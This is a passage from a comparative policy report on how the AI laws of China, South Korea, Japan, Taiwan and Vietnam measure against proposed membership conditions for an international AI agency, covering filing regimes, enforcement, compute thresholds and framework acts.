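The written rules are also weaker than the practice. The generative AI measures refer to the 2022 provisions for the filing procedure, and those provisions let a company file up to ten working days after it starts the service. A strict lawyer at an AI agency could object that the text doesn't require a filing before release. The human-like interaction measures remove most of this doubt because they expressly require companion services to submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. China therefore meets the permission condition both in its written rules and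 in practice. If the agency required real approval instead of a filing, China would have a much better claim than the EU, whose AI Act lets developers release a model without waiting for an answer.

### Filings and enforcement so far

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC added 48 in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert counts 72 more in March and April. That brought the total to 868 by the end of April, up from 190 in August 2024. Another 530 applications had registered locally because they run on a filed model.

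In July Shanghai added Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices, to the list, according to a headline in Yicai's *全国人大常委会将推进制定备案审查专门法律* (2026). The government does not publish unsuccessful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate.

China enforces these rules mostly through campaigns. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first stage of one campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. In February the campaign work targeted false content without an AI label, according to the same bulletin. Prosecutors also use ordinary criminal law. In January a court heard the appeal in what Merits & Tree describes as the first Chinese case in which an AI service provider received a criminal sentence over pornography.

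China meets the supervision condition easily. During an inspection, providers must explain where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work, and the CAC and other ministries can penalise violations. But the enforcement record is about content, so it doesn't show whether the same officials could judge if a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

### Models that never reach the public

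The generative AI measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer could train the country's most capable model and use it internally for a year, or sell it only abroad, without ever filing it. Products for business customers are a grey area, although Bit Wise reports hearing that officials interpret "public" fairly broadly. The exemption covers many models. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted about 305 models in China. Academic institutions had developed 60 of them, perhaps with no plan to release them.

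An AI agency would worry about this gap because some dangers arise before release, as the American test incidents in the summer of 2026 showed. The EU's exemption for research and testing raises a similar problem, but the Commission can at least argue that the EU's systemic-risk duties cover development, which the Chinese measures exclude outright.

The ethics review measures come closest to filling the gap. They require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work. Some high-risk projects also need an outside expert review. The measures appear to apply whether or not a system is released to the public. But Latham & Watkins describe the expert review as covering activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health, which is different from testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

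None of the main rules singles out the most capable models. The filing duty depends on a service's possible influence on the public, so a model in a laboratory need not be filed even if it is far stronger than a modest chatbot that must be. The early rules dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data protection, according to IAPP's *China's new AI rules*, and the 2026 rules added ethics and emotional dependence. China's main document on wider AI risks is a safety governance framework, which a standards committee under the CAC updated in September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it only recommends measures. China also has no special duty to report serious incidents with frontier models, a weakness that the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found in most of the 24 countries it assessed.

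China narrowly fails the frontier-model condition, because the condition requires duties specific to developers of frontier models and China has none. Belfield counted the 2023 measures as frontier regulation, and they do cover the strongest Chinese models once the public can use them. China would pass if the agency required only duties that cover such models.

### The general AI law in the legislature's plans

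The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 34 bills for the year, 15 carried over from earlier sessions and 19 for a first reading. AI appears only in a third category, outside these 34, for projects in preparation. Officials are to research and draft these projects, and the Standing Committee will review them if circumstances allow.

The government sounds more eager for a comprehensive AI law. The State Council's plan for 2026 calls for faster work on one, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported that the national planning agency promised in July to speed up an "AI Law". On 3 November the agency again promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law. China still had no unified AI law then, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

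Three days later, the Standing Committee ended a session in which it adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, among others, and ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions no AI bill. Chinese bills normally go through three readings, so an AI act before the second half of 2027 would be a surprise.

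China may put AI duties into a law on another subject before it passes a general AI act. In August the Standing Committee began reviewing a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Even if the revision passes, it will not count as an AI act because its main subject is traffic. China currently does not meet the statute condition.

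### Legal form or practical effect

A treaty could define a "national AI law" by form, as a law that the legislature has passed, or by effect, as any national rule that companies must obey. Of the five conditions that a state can already meet, the statute condition is based on form and the other four are based on effect. China's result changes a great deal if all five use the same definition.

| Condition | As defined | Only the legislature's laws count | Any binding national rule counts |
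|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Duties | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Supervision | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Frontier-model | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Permission | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The first reason to require a statute is durability, since ministries can rewrite their own rules without a vote in the legislature. China's ministries published a strict draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023 and a more lenient final version three months later. Practice changes even faster, and Bit Wise found that a company's experience of the filing process could be out of date within three months. An agency that certified China on the basis of these rules might have to recheck them constantly. Rules without a statute can also disappear quickly, as the American executive order on AI did when President Trump revoked it.

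A rule's legal form also affects its enforcement, because only a law can create heavy fines. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed moving the filing and assessment systems from ministry rules into higher-ranking law to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. Zhi also defended China's practice of regulating one area at a time and waiting until conditions are ripe to pass a unified law.

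The argument for judging AI rules by their effect rather than their legal form is that companies must obey them either way. A ministry's rule can stop a Chinese developer from launching a chatbot, just as a statute could. A test based on form alone would admit a state whose AI act only sets up an advisory council but exclude China, which has put 868 services through its filing system. Excluding China would also leave the agency without any control over DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which both released models with around a trillion parameters in the first half of 2026.

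An act of parliament also adds less assurance in China than in a country whose legislature can defy the government. The Standing Committee's plan puts legislation under Communist Party leadership and requires the committee to refer major legislative questions to the Party's central leadership. If those leaders wanted to abandon AI regulation, an act would slow them down and make the change more visible, but probably wouldn't stop them.

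The effect of a state's rules is the better test for admission, because an agency needs companies to be under real duties on the day their state joins. The worry about durability is a good reason for a treaty to oblige members to keep their rules in force and report any changes, but the treaty need not prescribe who writes the rules. Trager and colleagues' demand that standards be set in statute would then apply only where a ministry lacks the necessary powers, for example if the agency set minimum fines above what Chinese ministries can impose.

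If negotiators still insisted on an AI act, China could comply by passing a short law that wrote its existing filing system into statute. This would change little for its companies.

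## South Korea's AI Basic Act

Unlike China, South Korea has a general AI act. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and binds companies throughout the country, so South Korea meets the statute condition. Two of the other conditions are harder to judge, because the government has suspended most investigations and fines under the act for at least a year, and the act's duties for the most capable models may not apply to any existing model.

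### From nineteen bills to one act

The South Korean government first planned an AI law in December 2019. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes the next five years. Park, a law professor in Seoul, writes as a critic, having advised the government against copying the EU and later helped its AI council plan changes to the act.

Lawmakers proposed eleven AI bills in the legislature that sat from 2020 to 2024, and a subcommittee merged them in February 2023. Civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to a clause that would have let companies launch AI products first and left regulation for later. The merged bill lapsed, and the next legislature combined nineteen new bills, dropped the clause and passed the act on 26 December 2024. In committee, one chairman had argued for passing the bill right away and fixing any gaps by amendment.

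The act became law on 21 January 2025, a year before it took effect, and left many details to an enforcement decree, a regulation issued in the president's name. In April 2025 fourteen lawmakers proposed delaying the act by three years, but their bill did not get enough support in committee. Companies saw a draft of the decree in September 2025, but the final version appeared only one day before the act took effect.

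### Labels and high-impact uses

The act has three groups of duties for companies.

| Group | Which AI it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Generative AI and, for the advance notice, high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that a product uses AI; label AI-generated output |
| High-impact AI | AI in listed areas that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records |
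| Safety | Very large AI systems | Assess and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the government |

A chatbot can meet the labelling duty with a logo or a line of text on the screen. If users can download or share the output, the content itself needs a mark. This can be machine-readable if the service also tells the user at least once, visibly or audibly, that AI made the content. Realistic deepfakes must always carry a mark that people can recognise. The law firm Shin & Kim notes exceptions where the use of AI is obvious or a company uses it only internally. The act places no duty on people who post deepfakes, whereas China requires users to declare AI-generated content.

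The high-impact areas include energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring, loans and school assessment, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The duties for these areas began almost two years before the EU's high-risk duties are due to start. But the science ministry, which is in charge of the act, has interpreted them narrowly. For example, hiring software counts as high-impact only if it is fully automated. In January 2026 the ministry said that few uses currently qualified apart from self-driving cars that don't need a human ready to take over.

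The ministry also decided that a company using someone else's AI is normally a "user" whom the act protects. So if a firm buys software to choose between job applicants, the developer owes most of its duties to the firm. Park considers this a basic mistake, because the applicants are the people the software could harm.

South Korea meets the duties condition despite these weaknesses, because the labelling and notice rules alone are AI-specific duties that bind companies nationwide.

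### The science ministry's powers

The Ministry of Science and ICT can inspect companies and order them to correct a violation or suspend the activity, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Companies were worried about the power to investigate well before the act took effect. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports that the ministry promised in April 2025 to write exceptions into the decree, and that companies replied that the exceptions needed clear criteria.

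The maximum fine is KRW 30 million, or about $20,000, which is less than China's maximum for AI companions and far less than the EU's fines. A company can be fined directly for failing to give users advance notice, while a missing label first leads to a corrective order. Ignoring an order can also lead to a fine. The only serious penalty for a large developer would be an order to suspend its service.

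The act also covers foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market or Korean users. A company with no address or office in South Korea must name a domestic representative if it meets any of these thresholds, which International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists for American exporters:

- total revenue of at least KRW 1 trillion (about $662 million) in the previous year
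- revenue from AI services of at least KRW 10 billion (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea during the last three months of the year

A foreign company that has been fined for ignoring an order from the Ministry of Science and ICT may also have to name a domestic representative. This gives the ministry someone in South Korea to contact about an American or Chinese model, which would be useful to an international AI agency.

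Article 4 exempts AI that serves only national defence or national security. The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion, so an agency that rejected South Korea for this reason would also have to reject the EU's members.

### Whether suspended penalties count

The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year in January 2026. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the grace period covers investigations as well as fines. The ministry will make exceptions only for serious harm to society, such as deaths or human rights violations.

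By late September the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency, and companies were still unsure what they had to label and which uses counted as high-impact (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which has an obvious interest in mild enforcement, praised the act as an example for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*).

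South Korea still passes the supervision condition, which requires only that an authority be able to investigate and penalise breaches. The act gives the ministry these powers. The ministry has chosen not to use them in most cases during a grace period it introduced itself, but it can still act on the most serious ones. A company that releases an unlabelled deepfake today is breaking the law, though it will probably not be fined.

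This differs from a law that gives the regulator no powers yet. The EU, for example, would have failed the supervision condition for general-purpose models until August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Japan's act relies on government guidance and has no penalties to suspend.

There is a good argument for failing South Korea anyway. During the grace period the ministry will mostly not look for violations, so it may not learn about them until someone gets hurt. An AI agency would want a regulator to examine a dangerous model before that happens. The grace period, set at "at least one year", also has no end date. If suspended powers always count towards the requirement, a government could pass a strict law, renew the grace period every year and remain a member without ever enforcing it.

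The better solution is to admit such a state but give it a deadline for ending the suspension. Trager and colleagues' plan gives certified states some lead time to add trade bans, and an agency could do the same for enforcement. If the agency instead required active enforcement on joining, South Korea would not qualify until late January 2027 at the earliest.

It could take longer. The ministry is rewriting its guidelines on what counts as high-impact AI and hopes to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The ministry may not want to fine companies for misreading criteria it is still changing.

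### A threshold that may catch no model

The act's safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. This is ten times the EU's threshold and the same as Belfield's. The ministry chose the figure partly because American rules had used it.

The decree adds two further tests. The system must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be serious enough to have a broad and significant impact on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. The developer of a system that meets all three tests must identify, assess and reduce its risks from development through use. The developer must also set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the ministry. Officials called these duties a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), although the EU's duties for systemic-risk models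 had begun five months earlier.

No Korean model had reached 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, but a few American ones probably had. Park cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used 5×10^26 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 3.8×10^26. Newer models may well have passed the threshold too. These figures are uncertain because developers seldom publish how much computation they use. The ministry could find out by investigating, but it has suspended most investigations.

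A model that crosses the threshold must also use state-of-the-art technology and meet a risk test. The ministry might decide that GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, no longer uses state-of-the-art technology. The risk test leaves even more to the ministry's judgement. The safety duties might therefore apply to a handful of American models or to none.

South Korea passes the frontier-model condition because its law places specific duties on developers of very capable models. Requiring that the duties already apply to a domestic developer would make little sense, since only a few countries have one at this level. South Korea would fail such a test, and so would Malta, even though the EU's systemic-risk duties apply there. It is also better to have a law in force when the first Korean developer crosses the threshold than for the legislature to write one in a hurry afterwards.

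The agency would need to limit how high a state may set its threshold. Otherwise a government could choose 10^30 FLOP, promise strict duties above it and never have to apply them. The agency could require the law to cover the leading models available anywhere in the world, including those from foreign developers. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, South Korea would probably meet this requirement, provided that the ministry's two other tests did not exclude those models.

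The decree's training compute threshold could become less effective even if it stays the same. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues assume, developers could match a 10^26 FLOP model from January 2026 with about 3×10^25 FLOP a year later, and the new model would be exempt. Park points out that models also increasingly gain ability from the computation they use while answering, which a training threshold does not count. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a critique from an American think tank, also calls such thresholds blunt.

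### No filing before release

South Korea fails the permission condition. Companies must check before launch whether a product is high-impact, but they can do this themselves and don't have to ask the ministry to confirm the answer.

The act's closest equivalent to a filing is developers' duty to submit the results of safety work on very large models. The act does not explicitly require developers to submit these results before releasing the model, or to wait for a reply. The EU passes this condition only because its developers' notices should normally arrive before release. South Korea could perhaps pass without a new statute, because the act lets the science minister decide how developers submit their results. It would pass if the minister required the results before release.

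### Amendments in 2026

The legislature passed the first substantial amendments to the act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect. Some of them, including a reorganisation of the presidential AI council, began with the rest of the act on 22 January 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Others began on 21 July. These encourage public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and they provide support for people who have difficulty using AI, as 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported. Another amendment, passed in October, requires training data from government projects to be available through a national data platform, according to 이's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026). None of these amendments changes South Korea's results on the six conditions.

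The presidential council wants larger changes. In its action plan, it tells the ministry to prepare amendments that would protect everyone an AI system affects, not just its users, and divide duties more clearly between developers, distributors and the companies that use AI. In November its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said that other ministries should follow the Basic Act when they write their own AI laws (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*). Repeal therefore looks unlikely, which should reassure an agency worried about how long a member's rules will last.

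According to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026), lawmakers proposed nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, and all nine were still pending in early August. Several concern labelling AI-generated content, including one that would exempt simple edits such as colour correction. Another bill would require companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do.

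The bill that matters most for an AI agency would let the government designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. If the final text allowed designation below 10^26 FLOP, the government could apply safety duties to a dangerous model without first establishing how much computation was used to train it.

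## Japan's and Taiwan's AI acts, which place few duties on companies

Japan and Taiwan each have an AI act in force. Both are framework acts, which set principles, create government bodies and require officials to write plans, but place few duties on companies. A framework act whose main aim is to support an industry is also known as a promotion act. In East Asia many such laws are called "basic acts", but a law with that name can still impose duties and fines, as South Korea's AI Basic Act does.

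### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles and no penalties.

| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| 7 | Companies that develop, provide or use AI must cooperate with government measures |
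| 13 | The government writes guidelines in line with international norms |
| 16 | The government gathers information, analyses cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice |
| 18 | The cabinet adopts a basic plan for AI |
| 19–28 | An AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all other ministers join, drafts the plan and coordinates policy |

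Article 7 of Japan's act is in effect the only article that addresses companies, according to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers. Half of it merely encourages them to use more AI. The other half, the duty to cooperate, is worded more firmly and applies even to a firm whose staff only use a chatbot. In April 2025 the responsible minister told the Diet that the act also covers foreign companies doing business with people in Japan.

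*Japan's AI governance* (Godsoe and Terada) reports that the cabinet adopted the first basic plan in December 2025, with public investment of JPY 1 trillion (about $6.3 billion) over five years. The cabinet intends to revise the plan every year for now. In the second plan, from July 2026, the government promises to use Article 16 more quickly and to review the act continuously.

The details for companies are in non-binding guidelines. The headquarters issued one set under Article 13 in December 2025. These cover governance, transparency, safety, business continuity and the treatment of data owners, and encourage developers to work on watermarks and other ways to identify AI output. The communications and economy ministries publish the more practical *AI Guidelines for Business*. The current version, 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026 and added coverage of the risks of AI agents and of AI that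 controls physical machines.

An expert group has been revising the risk section of the business guidelines since August, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The government has also drafted rules that urge generative AI companies to disclose how they collect training data, but these would not be binding either (Japan Today, *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*).

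### Investigations that companies could ignore

Japan's government has used its Article 16 power to investigate, and some companies refused to cooperate. A Cabinet Office working group disclosed this on 18 November 2026 in an outline for changing the act, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). The outline doesn't name the companies or describe the investigations.

Those companies appear to have neglected their duty to cooperate under Article 7, and the act gave the government no way to punish them. Officials could perhaps name such a company in public, an option One Asia Lawyers found in press reports. But when the Diet was considering the act, committees in both houses asked the government not to burden companies with excessive demands for information.

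Members of the working group had raised a different problem in October, according to the summary of the minutes in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). Article 16 assumes that someone's rights have already been infringed, so it may not let the government ask for a report when harm is only likely.

### Japan's case for relying on existing law

Japan chose this approach because it already had laws against most of the harms that AI might cause. In December 2024 a government panel recommended limiting new legal rules to matters that companies could not be expected to handle voluntarily (Jiji Press, *AI事業者協力へ法整備*, 2024). A Cabinet Office summary (2025) describes the act as an addition to the criminal code and industry-specific laws. It also notes that Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and that many citizens were anxious about the technology.

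These older laws apply to AI companies. Godsoe and Terada point out that data protection law covers personal information in training data and prompts, and that manufacturers are strictly liable for defects in products with built-in AI. AI-enabled medical devices need a review before sale. In August 2025 three large newspaper groups sued the American company Perplexity, alleging it had copied more than 100,000 articles without permission. Courts may eventually treat compliance with the voluntary guidelines as evidence of reasonable care, which would give companies a legal reason to follow them.

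Existing law works reasonably well when a victim can identify the harm and sue, or when a regulator already supervises the product. It works less well for the most capable models. One member of the working group noted that industry laws apply close to the point of use, so no rules cover a model while a company is developing and testing it.

The government now seems to agree. In November its officials divided AI by capability and by type of risk, and concluded that binding law was needed mainly for highly capable AI and for certain risks, such as cyberattacks and terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Existing laws and guidelines would still cover everything else. Japan therefore no longer defends its approach for the models that most concern an AI agency, though it still does for ordinary AI products.

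### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

Taiwan's legislature passed its AI act on 23 December 2025, which Morrison Foerster list as the date of enactment. The president promulgated it on 14 January 2026, in an order published in issue 7837 of the official gazette of 總統府 (2026), Taiwan's presidential office. The act took effect the same day, according to the official notice.

The act has only 20 articles. It sets seven principles for the government's AI policy, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* describes as core concepts that the government must follow:

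- AI should support social fairness and a sustainable environment.
- People should keep their autonomy and be able to oversee AI.
- AI should use as little personal data as possible.
- AI systems should work reliably and withstand attacks.
- AI should be transparent, and people should be able to get an explanation of it.
- AI should treat people fairly and not discriminate.
- Someone should be accountable for what AI does.

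Under Article 2 of Taiwan's act, the National Science and Technology Council is the lead authority, and other ministries handle AI in their own fields. The digital ministry has issued version 1.0 of its framework for classifying AI risks, which other ministries can use for their own rules. In May 2026 the premier announced a national AI strategy committee and a first development blueprint, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026).

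The government must also review its existing laws and regulations by January 2028, two years after the act took effect. Where they conflict with the act or leave gaps, it must amend, repeal or add to them. Until then, according to Tseng in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act 2026*, each ministry fills the gaps by interpreting the act, and new technology has priority over older rules as long as the seven principles are respected. 章忠信 (2026), in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, similarly describes the act as pushing ministries to write the operative laws.

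Lawyers mostly agree that the act does not yet bind companies. Li and Hsiung, in *AI Watch*, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) conclude that it imposes no obligations on the private sector. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act including design requirement enters into force*, however, classifies it as a design requirement for providers and users of AI.

The disagreement probably comes from a rule that high-risk AI applications must carry warnings. Companies can't know whether their applications need warnings until officials decide which ones are high-risk, so the rule has little practical effect for now.

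### Whether a framework act is enough

If a treaty asked only for "national AI legislation", both acts would qualify, and the agency would not have to judge another country's policy. A stricter requirement would exclude Japan, a large economy and an important supplier to the chip industry, from the agency's first negotiations.

A framework act can also help a state adopt the agency's standards later. Article 13 bases Japan's guidelines on international norms, so the headquarters could add a new standard to them without a vote in the Diet. Taiwan's ministries have already been ordered to update their laws. Voluntary rules also have some effect. By December 2025, 24 organisations had reported on their practices under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme, initiated by Japan, for developers of advanced AI.

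But the proposals for an agency rely on national officials who can demand documents and penalise companies, and Japan's officials have already asked for cooperation and failed to get it. The companies that volunteer for a G7 scheme are also unlikely to be the ones an agency most needs to inspect. If a framework act were enough, a country that wanted to become a compute haven could gain the benefits of membership by passing a short statement of principles and appointing a committee.

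This second argument is stronger, because a requirement that a state can meet without regulating any company does not protect the other members. A framework act is better treated as a first step. An agency could give such a state observer status at first, and full benefits once its companies have enforceable duties.

### Results now and after Japan's planned amendments

Japan and Taiwan pass the statute condition but fail the other four conditions that a state can currently meet. Japan's results could soon change, because on 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill to strengthen the country's AI act, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report. The government has not yet submitted the bill to the Diet.

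| Condition | Japan now | Japan if the bill passes as outlined | Taiwan now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Duties | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Supervision | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Frontier-model | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Permission | Fails | Probably fails | Fails |

Whether Japan fails the duties condition is debatable. Article 7 is a legal duty that is specific to AI and applies nationwide. But it doesn't specify what a company must do, and the working group probably wouldn't propose a new duty to report to the government if companies already had a usable one. Even if an agency accepted Article 7, Japan would still fail the supervision condition because it cannot penalise a company that refuses to cooperate.

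Taiwan would pass the duties condition once officials decided which applications are high-risk and companies had to add warnings to them. That would not satisfy the frontier-model condition, because a duty to add warnings does not require companies to assess the risks of powerful models.

The working group's outline of 18 November would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. It would cover foreign services if enough people in Japan used them. The government could demand information and order improvements, but companies would face penalties only for defying a demand or order, not for poor safety measures themselves. This arrangement is enough for the supervision condition and is similar to how South Korea treats missing labels.

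*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to JPY 100 million (about $628,000), on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year. The working group's outline did not contain these figures, and the Diet could change them.

The outline also leaves open how capable a model must be before the duties apply. One view at the October meeting was that Japan should measure capability as well as training computation, because the computation needed for a given capability will fall. Google asked the working group to avoid duties that apply before release, while Anthropic supported binding rules for frontier developers, including a risk report every six months. The outline does not require companies to file a model with the government before releasing it, so Japan would probably still fail the permission condition.

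### Taiwan's law and its lack of a UN seat

An AI agency open only to states that the UN recognises would have to exclude Taiwan, even if Taiwan passed a law identical to the EU's AI Act. In 1971 the UN General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's only lawful representative, and Taiwan has been outside the UN and its specialised agencies ever since.

Taiwan has no seat at ICAO, one of the models for Trager and colleagues' plan, even though it manages a busy stretch of East Asian airspace. ICAO let Taiwanese officials attend its 2013 assembly as guests, with Beijing's consent, but did not invite them to the next one, in 2016.

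The World Trade Organization avoided the problem by admitting customs territories as well as states. Taiwan joined in January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", three weeks after China. An AI agency could copy this wording to give Taiwan a seat and a vote. If China were a founding member, it would probably have to agree, and it may see less reason to agree now than it did then.

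Certifying Taiwan without making it a member would be easier to negotiate. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would judge jurisdictions, which need not be sovereign states. The agency could examine Taiwan's law, certify Taiwan and inspect its data centres under a separate agreement, much as the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan would have to follow standards it had no vote on, but its companies would keep their access to members' markets.

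Without such an arrangement, members of a chip agreement like Belfield's would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced AI chips to Taiwan, where most of those chips are made.

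## Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Russia and other recent AI acts

Between November 2025 and July 2026, Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Russia each adopted an AI act. All three acts are at least partly in force, so these states meet the statute condition. The duties the acts place on companies differ widely. Vietnam requires companies to notify a ministry before they launch many AI products. Kazakhstan's act follows the EU's approach but is shorter and looser, while Russia's is mainly about helping Russian companies build large models. El Salvador and Peru passed their acts earlier, mainly to promote the use of AI.

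### Vietnam's three levels of risk

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The official text, the National Assembly's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), covers the research, development, supply, deployment and use of AI in Vietnam, except for activities that serve only defence, security or cryptography. Foreign companies active in Vietnam must also comply.

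A company's duties depend on its role and on how risky the system is. A provider puts a system on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses one in its business. The provider has to classify the system before anyone deploys it. The three levels work as follows, according to *Vietnam's multi-layered AI development framework* (Nguyen and Nguyen) and later rules:

| Risk level | Which systems | Main duties |
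|---|---|---|
| High | Systems on a list from the prime minister | Notify the ministry, assess conformity with the rules, manage risks, check data quality and provide human oversight |
| Medium | Systems that may confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI | Notify the ministry and, on request, explain how the system works |
| Low | All other systems | Answer to the authorities if there are signs of a violation or harm |

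The act also bans some uses outright, such as exploiting the weaknesses of children and other vulnerable groups.

The government filled in many details with Decree 142, which took effect on 1 May 2026. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated audio, images and video, and deployers must notify the public about any such content that could mislead them, such as deepfakes. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) lists exceptions for technical edits, internal content and research.

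Companies must also report serious incidents, whatever the system's risk level. These include deaths, serious harm to health, major property damage and disruption to essential services. The first report is due within 72 hours for urgent incidents and within five working days for others, with a follow-up due within 15 days. China has no comparable duty for frontier models. However, Vietnam's definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, so a model escaping its test environment without damaging anything might not count.

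The prime minister's list of high-risk systems came into force on 15 August 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it contains 46 systems: 31 in transport, seven concerning ethnicity and religion, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in litigation. Only systems on this list carry the high-risk duties, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. A general-purpose model is therefore not high-risk merely because it is very capable, and Vietnam fails the frontier-model condition because the developer of such a model has no special duty to test it for dangerous abilities.

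### Notification before launch in Vietnam

Before deployment, the provider of a medium-risk or high-risk system must prepare a file describing the system's purpose, users, main input data and risk controls, but generally does not have to disclose source code, model parameters or raw training data. The provider then reports the risk level to the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national online portal, which automatically issues an identification code.

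The medium-risk level probably includes most public chatbots and image generators, since people can easily mistake their output for human work. Vietnam's notification duty could therefore apply to about as many products as China's filing. But in Vietnam the provider classifies the product and gets a code automatically, whereas in China an official has to test it first.

The Vietnamese Prime Minister's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) specifies how the provider of each listed system must show compliance. Some providers need a certificate from an outside body before anyone uses the system, while others may assess it themselves. Foreign providers that need a certificate must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative in Vietnam, although Decree 142 does not explain how this applies to services supplied online from abroad.

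Vietnam meets the permission condition because a filing is enough. But by 5 June 2026, five weeks after the decree took effect, the government had not opened the filing portal or announced another way to file. An agency that assessed implementation as well as legal texts would want to see the portal working before certifying Vietnam.

### Missing fines and long transition periods

Companies that already operated an AI system on 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance, according to PPC Land. Under Decision 33, listed systems that start operating in the six months after 15 August 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply. Few if any high-risk systems therefore had to comply in full by early December 2026.

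Vietnam still meets the duties condition, because its transition period covers only older systems. A company that has launched a chatbot since March 2026 already has to label content, report incidents and notify the ministry.

It is doubtful whether Vietnam's act meets the supervision condition. The Ministry of Science and Technology is the responsible authority, but it also needs a way to penalise companies. Comparitech's *AI legislation*, a ranking of 178 countries, records the act as including punishments for non-compliance. But Vietnamese officials can fine a company only for conduct that the law specifically lists as a violation, and the government normally issues that list by decree.

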